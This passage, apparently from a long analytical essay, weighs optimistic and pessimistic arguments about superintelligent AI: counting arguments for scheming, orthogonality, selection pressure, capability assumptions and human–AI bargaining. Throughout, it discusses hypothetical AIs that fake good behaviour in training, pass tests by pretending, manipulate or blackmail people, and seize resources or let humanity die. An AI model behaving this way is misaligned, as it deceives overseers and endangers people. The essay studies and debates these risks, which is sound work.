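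He then asks whether such an agent is at least as likely to choose an option as its alternative, more likely to choose it, or practically certain to. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. In one position the agent can get A or B, and in another it can get any of the three. If C is its favorite, it chooses the second position. Otherwise it doesn't care and flips a coin. With each outcome equally likely to be its favorite, it chooses the second position with probability

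1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

Suppose instead that extra money would help the agent achieve any outcome. Without the money, it can give its favorite outcome a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the other two. With the money, those chances become 80% and 10%. Every agent in the set would take the money if it were free. So on these assumptions, extra options attract most agents, while a general gain in effectiveness attracts all of them.

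But it isn't obvious that ignorance justifies these weights or any others. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If you draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circle.
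- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to be in the half of the radius nearer the center.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until someone says how the line is drawn. Similarly, we can't say how likely a "random" AI is to be friendly without saying what process picks its goal.

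### The argument over counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a counting argument from a report on scheming by Carlsmith. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. A great many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that behaves well for its own reasons needs a fairly specific goal. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. (Carlsmith himself finds a looser version more convincing, on which there are enough ways to end up with a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously.)

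Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose a network has learned the right answers to 6 out of 10 yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer the other four, and only one is completely right. If all 16 were equally likely, the network would answer all four correctly only one time in 16.

Their real example is a network trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to the rest, but networks trained this way still do well on problems they haven't seen. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

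Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training could have produced networks like these but didn't. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't judge how likely training is to produce a schemer from the number of possible schemers, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

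Several people in the discussion replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many different networks can compute the same function, and simpler functions have more networks that compute them. Suppose a program has 100 bits. A rule for addition takes up 20 of them, and the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule. A list of memorized answers takes up 60 bits, so only 2⁴⁰ programs contain the list. If we count programs instead of functions, the rule is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as the list. So a counting argument can predict that networks generalize.

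One commenter thought this kind of counting still gave reason to worry about an AI's goals. An AI that takes its goal from whatever random data is in its memory needs a shorter description than one whose goal is helpfulness. If it were capable enough, it could get high scores by pretending to be helpful, whatever its random goal was.

Another commenter answered that once we weight goals by simplicity, counting them adds nothing to the argument. A lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%, even though nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong.

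This exchange seems to leave counting arguments much weaker than either side's headline claim suggests. Belrose and Pope show that we can't count whatever is convenient, though their critics show that a better count might still be informative. But making that count requires knowing which goals training favors, which would leave little need to count.

Defenders of counting can fall back on the claim that friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any reasonable weighting. When a commenter said this under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the author called it a counting argument about counting arguments. The author added that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet producing legs turned out not to be hard for a selection process. We don't know how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces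 AIs that won't kill us. The author accepted that counting gives us some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train AIs.

### Whether the same AI could have another goal

The test assumes that an AI could have the same abilities with a different goal. This is close to what Arbital calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. If the strong form is false, an argument might fail the test only because we imagined an AI that couldn't exist.

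*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is never independent of goals, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but a language model learns mostly from human writing and has never had to find food, so its intelligence may depend on different values or on none in particular.

Belrose and Pope doubt that AIs will have a separate goal to swap. They see a goal as a way of summarizing patterns in an AI's behavior, and they describe a hospital's AI system to show how little we may learn from an explicit objective. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the language model proposed vastly more plans, the system would pick ones that fooled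 the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits.

Replacing the second program wouldn't make this system brilliant at pursuing some other goal, so we learn little about it from the test. The test is better suited to AIs that can plan flexibly towards distant outcomes, and most limit arguments are about such AIs.

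*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026) objects more radically. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but argues that goals like paperclips will tend to lose out when AIs improve themselves and compete. A paperclip maximizer has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Its rivals might just want to become more intelligent and keep their options open, so they wouldn't have to do either.

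Even a small disadvantage of this kind could matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose the rival increases its resources by 10% a year and the paperclip AI by 9%. If they start equal, the rival is about 2.5 times as large after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. But if the paperclip AI had started 10,000 times as large, it would still be slightly ahead after a thousand years, and it could have used that time to shut the rival down. lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux and answers that even an AI without rivals would have to keep thinking hard to stay in control.

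Arbital answers the claim that a paperclip AI would be at a disadvantage by arguing that it can do science "for now" because science will help it make paperclips later. If you can see that more curiosity would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent AI can see it too. lumpenspace grants that an AI can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but doubts that a narrow goal would survive a long series of changes to the AI's understanding and design. lumpenspace's evidence comes mostly from humans, whose drive to explore the next valley has grown into mapping the cosmic microwave background. lumpenspace admits, citing Las Vegas, that people also keep their old drives.

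A commenter doubted that competition favors intelligence, since ants are enormously successful. If tiny programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt each other's useful tricks, huge numbers of simple ones might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

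If selection works as lumpenspace expects, the result supports pessimistic conclusions more than optimistic ones. An AI that wants more intelligence for its own sake could always use more energy and computers, and nothing in the argument implies that it would care about people. lumpenspace doesn't claim that peaceful coexistence is likely.

Selection could also favor friendly AIs. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI improves slowly and people delete any system that misbehaves, the survivors will tend to be friendly. The commenter adds an important condition, that the AIs aren't deceptive. Suppose that out of 100 AIs, 60 are friendly, 30 misbehave openly, and 10 misbehave only when nobody is looking. Deleting the 30 raises the friendly share from 60% to about 86%, but also raises the deceptive share from 10% to about 14%.

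### Repairing an argument that fails

Training isn't a random draw from possible minds, so a conclusion that depends on an AI's goals can still be well supported by evidence about the goals that training produces. In one experiment that came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it, even though it could have learned astronomically many strange rules from the mixed examples.

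Thorstad describes failures of the same kind. One AI learned to collect keys as well as open chests with them. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. He argues that such mistakes become rarer as developers train more capable systems in a wider range of situations. This is encouraging, but a more capable system might hide a bad goal, which these simple ones couldn't have done.

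Pessimistic arguments also need evidence about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained with current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that they will kill us as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the claim about preferences is supported by an analogy with evolution rather than a testable theory. The objection doesn't show that the claim is false. But the claim is about what AIs will want, so instrumental convergence can't establish it.

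Evidence can make it likely that an AI has the intended goal even if few of the possible AIs do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 1 in 1,000 of the AIs a training process might produce has the intended goal. Developers run tests that an AI with this goal always passes, but 1% of the others also pass, either because they are pretending or because the tests don't cover the situations where their goals would change their behavior. Out of 100,000 possible AIs, 100 with the intended goal and 999 others would pass, so an AI that passes has about a 9% chance of having the intended goal. If better tests let through only 1 in 10,000 of the others, the chance rises to about 91%. A pass rate that low is much harder to achieve when models can tell that they are being tested.

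An optimist with evidence this good could reasonably conclude that a particular AI would treat people well, even though the conclusion fails the test. A pessimist could reasonably conclude the opposite by showing that some training method reliably produces AIs that want unlimited resources and don't care who gets hurt. In both cases the conclusion would apply only to AIs trained that way, and only as long as their goals stayed the same as they became more capable.

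## Do both sides raise only the abilities that suit them?

Swapping an AI's goal while keeping its abilities fixed won't catch a mistake about those abilities. One common mistake is to assume that the AI can do anything when that helps the conclusion, and that it has ordinary limits when it doesn't. Weak chess players often plan this way, setting a trap that works only if the opponent is sharp enough to notice an undefended bishop but not to wonder why it is undefended.

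A pessimist might describe an AI that can rebuild the solar system but can't find a way to keep people alive while it does so. An optimist might describe one that can calculate the exact cost of a war but can't build a machine to do the work it pays people to do. Either could be right, but each would have to explain why the AI has one ability and lacks the other.

### Robbing a bank to win at Go

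Müller and Cannon accuse pessimists of raising only the abilities that suit their argument, and give the example of "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of the program AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at Go. Pessimists expect such an AI to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they apparently don't expect it to realize that killing everyone would be bad, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

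An ordinary Go program cannot plan a bank robbery, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To argue that an AI would be dangerous, pessimists have to assume it can consider its wider situation. Müller and Cannon think people use the same ability when they reconsider their goals. They ask why the AI would consider robbing a bank but not consider ethics, and they say that drawing the line there "seems to be arbitrary".

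Häggström answers that a thought can be accessible to an AI in a weak or a strong sense. It is weakly accessible if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, including whether killing is bad. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a smarter person is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

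Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, this is false, because "everything else" includes the number of wins. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering, the AI may well agree. Häggström expects it to react with something like "Yes, but so what", because it cares only about Go.

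The same distinction helps with other thoughts on the list. The AI would need to know that stabbing people hurts them, along with other such facts, to predict what people will do. It could also understand the further claim that it should therefore avoid stabbing them, without being moved by it. The list also includes the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Pessimists don't need to deny that the AI would think this, since it could help the AI win.

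The line isn't arbitrary for an AI with a fixed goal, because the AI acts on the thoughts that help it win and can understand the others without acting on them. Häggström admits that this answer fails if moral truths would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind. Müller and Cannon's objection still applies to a pessimist who says the AI is too narrow to understand ethics, because an AI that narrow wouldn't think of the bank either.

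### How powerful the AI has to be

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes a broader complaint in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He says pessimists imagine an AI with "all the attributes of God", and he argues that intelligence is much less useful than that. Stephen Hawking couldn't have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns went after emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed. Cegłowski also points out that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if stranded on a desert island, because much of what we call intelligence belongs to a whole civilization.

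MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an AI could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. People also respond to arguments, wages and blackmail, which makes them easier to influence than cats. The emus won one campaign, but repeated encounters favor whichever side adapts faster. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. A rack of servers would be less like one castaway than like several villages of Einsteins who instantly share whatever any of them learns.

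Cegłowski's examples are good evidence that intelligence isn't enough for every task, but pessimists don't need it to be. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI points out that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite or make an AI omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there are plenty of things we can't do.

Dean Ball makes a newer version of the complaint in *2023*, an essay he published in 2026 after working on AI policy in the Trump White House. He says pessimists are too willing to settle questions about what a superintelligence could do with "After all, it's superintelligence." One of his targets is Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few frames of a falling apple.

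Ball thinks most interesting facts can't be worked out from first principles. He argues that if a dry planet were about to get rain, no amount of intelligence would let you predict exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years, so you would have to wait and see. Other knowledge is secret or spread across an organization. For example, no single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything its staff collectively know. Taking over the world would require capital, secrets and dealings with many unpredictable systems, so Ball expects even a misaligned AI with no safeguards to fail.

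*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, argues that the AI only has to be better than us, not omnipotent. This seems right for limits that humans share. If neither side can predict the rivers exactly, the side with the better forecast still has an advantage. A commenter adds that Ball's argument would also prove that humans can't cause human extinction.

But Ball has a stronger point about capital, factories and secrets, because people already have them and an AI would have to get them from us. These things protect us as long as we keep control of them. The reply quotes Ball's description of a future with AI embedded in much of America's critical infrastructure, which suggests that people may hand over a lot of this control voluntarily. Ball also promotes automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. If an AI controlled these laboratories,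 the need for experiments would hold it back less.

Pessimists can also be selective about when an AI gets each ability. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano says he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AIs will be for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects AIs to suggest ideas and spot problems in proposals, at least in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. Pessimists who expect the dangerous abilities to come first need to give a reason. They could argue, for example, that AIs will get good at weapons before alignment because it is easier to tell whether a weapon works than whether an AI is safe.

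### An AI that sees only the gains from peace

Optimists who expect an AI to bargain or trade with us assume it has enough foresight to estimate its chances in a war, see what both sides would lose, and value deals whose benefits come decades later. But the same foresight would help it prepare for a time when it no longer needs us. An AI that can design a good contract with its human workers may also be able to design robots to replace them, or agree with other AIs not to compete for their labor.

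Yudkowsky compares hoping to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to planning to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault valued the Oreo at more than $77, he wouldn't pay you that much if he could get one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding cheaper suppliers or making what it wants itself.

Steven Byrnes blames some of this selectiveness on training in economics. In the discussion under his 2025 post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he says that many economists have one set of intuitions about labor and another about capital, and that both mislead them about AGI. In his view, they picture machines taking over particular jobs, as in the past, whereas AGI would be "something entirely new". An economics professor agreed that colleagues tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be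 a tool that people use. Another commenter found the post uncharitable because a growing number of economists do study AI that could transform the economy. In Restrepo's model, for example, AIs can do every essential kind of work.

One commenter questioned whether AIs could replace people as customers, because people buy things for their own sake and AIs might not. Byrnes replied that an AI with an ambitious project would buy whatever the project required. Jeff Bezos, who dreamed as a child of working on rockets, now spends about $2 billion a year on a rocket company. So an optimist who accepts that AIs could make everything but expects them to need us as buyers has to explain why AIs would have no projects of their own.

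### Moving to another reassurance

Yudkowsky complains that some people answer his point about the size of the solar system by saying that AIs will love us like parents. They won't stay to hear that reassurance refuted either, he says, and by the third they have returned to the first. He thinks that anyone who wants to understand a complicated subject has to care about "which particular exact argument steps are valid", whether or not they agree with the conclusion. Similarly, someone who answers the reply to Ball by saying that many AIs will keep each other in check is no longer arguing that superintelligence will be weak.

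This is a fair complaint about people who never admit that their first argument was wrong. But it is reasonable to have several reasons for a conclusion, and they may come from different people. Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people come to him with different ideas about why we would survive.

Having several reassurances helps less if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are three, each with a 30% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That chance could be as low as 30% if all three depend on the AI caring about us a little, because they may then be right or wrong together.

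Some reassurances also can't apply to the same AI at the same time. An AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by sparing Earth, but it would hardly need human workers. An AI that still needs human workers can probably get resources only from Earth, so it would lose much more by leaving Earth to us. An optimist could rely on trade in the early years and on the abundance of resources in space later, but would then have to explain what protects us in between.

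Pessimists switch arguments too. Christiano says that Yudkowsky often moves between claiming that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano agrees with the first claim and disagrees with the second. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes a similar "switcheroo", in which people argue that hostile AI is possible in theory and then treat it as likely.

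### Raising every ability together

A more even-handed way to predict what a superintelligence would do is to increase all the relevant abilities at once, including the inconvenient ones.

| What increases | Which way it pushes | How the effect depends on the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of people | Either way | It helps the AI serve us or manipulate us |
| Ease of seizing what we have | Against us | It matters for any goal that more resources serve, unless the AI cares enough about us |
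| Cheapness of keeping us alive | For us | It matters only if the AI has some reason to keep us alive |
| Independence from human labor | Against us | It removes a reason to keep us that would apply to most goals |
| Coordination among AIs | Either way | They could agree to protect us, or to divide what we own |
| Ability to make binding promises | For us, if we can check them and have something to offer | An AI with almost any goal could gain from a good enough deal |

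The sizes of the effects matter, so we can't just count the rows that favor each side. Let *L* be the share of its eventual resources that an AI expects to lose by trying to seize everything. *L* includes the risk of failure, the damage from fighting and the loss of people's work. Other AIs can increase *L* by defending us or reduce it by joining in.

As in the case of an AI that spares us because we cost so little, *c* is the share it would lose by keeping us alive, and *w* is the share it would give up because it cares about us. If we accept a bargain that gives us only enough to survive, the bargain is worth 1 − *c* + *w* to the AI, while seizing everything and letting us die is worth 1 − *L*. The AI prefers the bargain when

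*L* + *w* > *c*

The table uses invented numbers for an AI at three stages of its development.

| Stage | *L* | *c* | AI with *w* = 0 | AI with *w* = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | Bargains | Bargains |
| Middle | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | Lets us die | Lets us die |
| Late | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | Lets us die | Keeps us alive |

The indifferent AI bargains only at the early stage, when it would lose too much in a fight. The AI that cares about us slightly is safe at the early stage for the same reason, and safe at the late stage because sparing us takes so few resources, but it is dangerous in the middle stage.

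Other numbers would give other results. If *c* had already fallen to 10⁻⁵ by the middle stage, both AIs would bargain there. If *L* were still 10⁻⁸ at the late stage, even the indifferent AI would prefer a bargain to a fight. For an AI that doesn't care about us, the result depends on whether the resources needed to keep us alive shrink faster than the risk of seizing everything, which we can't tell just from the claim that everything gets easier for a superintelligence.

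Binding promises could make a large difference here. If the AI committed itself at the early stage, it would have to keep the bargain later, when it would rather break it. It might have a good reason to commit if people would otherwise shut it down. But people would need to tell a real commitment from a fake one while they still had the power to refuse. And even a real commitment would give people only what they had asked for, which in this example is bare survival.

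### An ability the AI has no reason to use

It can be reasonable to say that an AI will use its intelligence for one thing and not another. Cegłowski thinks a paperclip maximizer would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips instead of trying to destroy the universe, because complex minds tend to have complex motives. MIRI replies that a complex system can have a simple goal, as when a company organizes thousands of people to maximize its value. An AI that judged plans by how many paperclips they would produce would build a factory instead of writing poetry, even if it were a brilliant poet.

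An optimist can use the same kind of explanation. An AI might be able to rob us but have no more interest in doing so than the paperclip maximizer has in writing poetry. This argument is consistent, but the optimist needs evidence that the AI has such goals.

Cegłowski also describes a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play World of Warcraft. He suggests that an AI might be just as unambitious and use its "hyperpersuasion" only to get people to bring it brownies. This is a joke, but it assumes the AI is much more persuasive than the story about the cat does. MIRI agrees that AIs with limited ambitions may be possible, but it thinks researchers will have to work out how to build them deliberately, because companies make money from AIs that solve more problems.

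Yudkowsky gives two further reasons not to rely on an AI being lazy. Nobody has ever offered an unambitious person the universe, so we don't know that such a person would turn it down. And the laziest thing an AI could do might be to build a hard-working AI to do everything for it.

The asymmetry is harder to defend when the AI would have a reason to use the ability in both cases. An AI that hires people because they are cheap has the same reason to look for something cheaper. An AI that wants people to survive, even slightly, has a reason to look for a way to keep them alive that takes few resources, so a pessimist can't assume it will overlook one.

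Trust between humans and AIs is a less clear case. If AIs can inspect each other's minds but we can't inspect theirs, we have good reason to expect them to trust each other more than we can trust them. But an AI with a lot to gain from our trust would have a reason to look for a promise simple enough for us to check. It might not find one, and an AI that wanted nothing from us wouldn't look.

### Questions to ask

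A reader can put these questions to an argument about what a sufficiently intelligent AI would do, whether its conclusion is hopeful or bleak:

- Is it the same AI, at the same time, in every step?
- If there is something the AI can't do, what stops it, and does that also stop the people it is dealing with?
- If the AI can do something but won't, is the reason its goals or its situation, and what is the evidence?
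- Would the AI gain by using the same ability somewhere that the argument leaves it out?
- If the AI became much more capable in every way, would the conclusion get stronger, get weaker or reverse?
- When someone offers a second argument for the same conclusion, could it fail for the same reason as the first?
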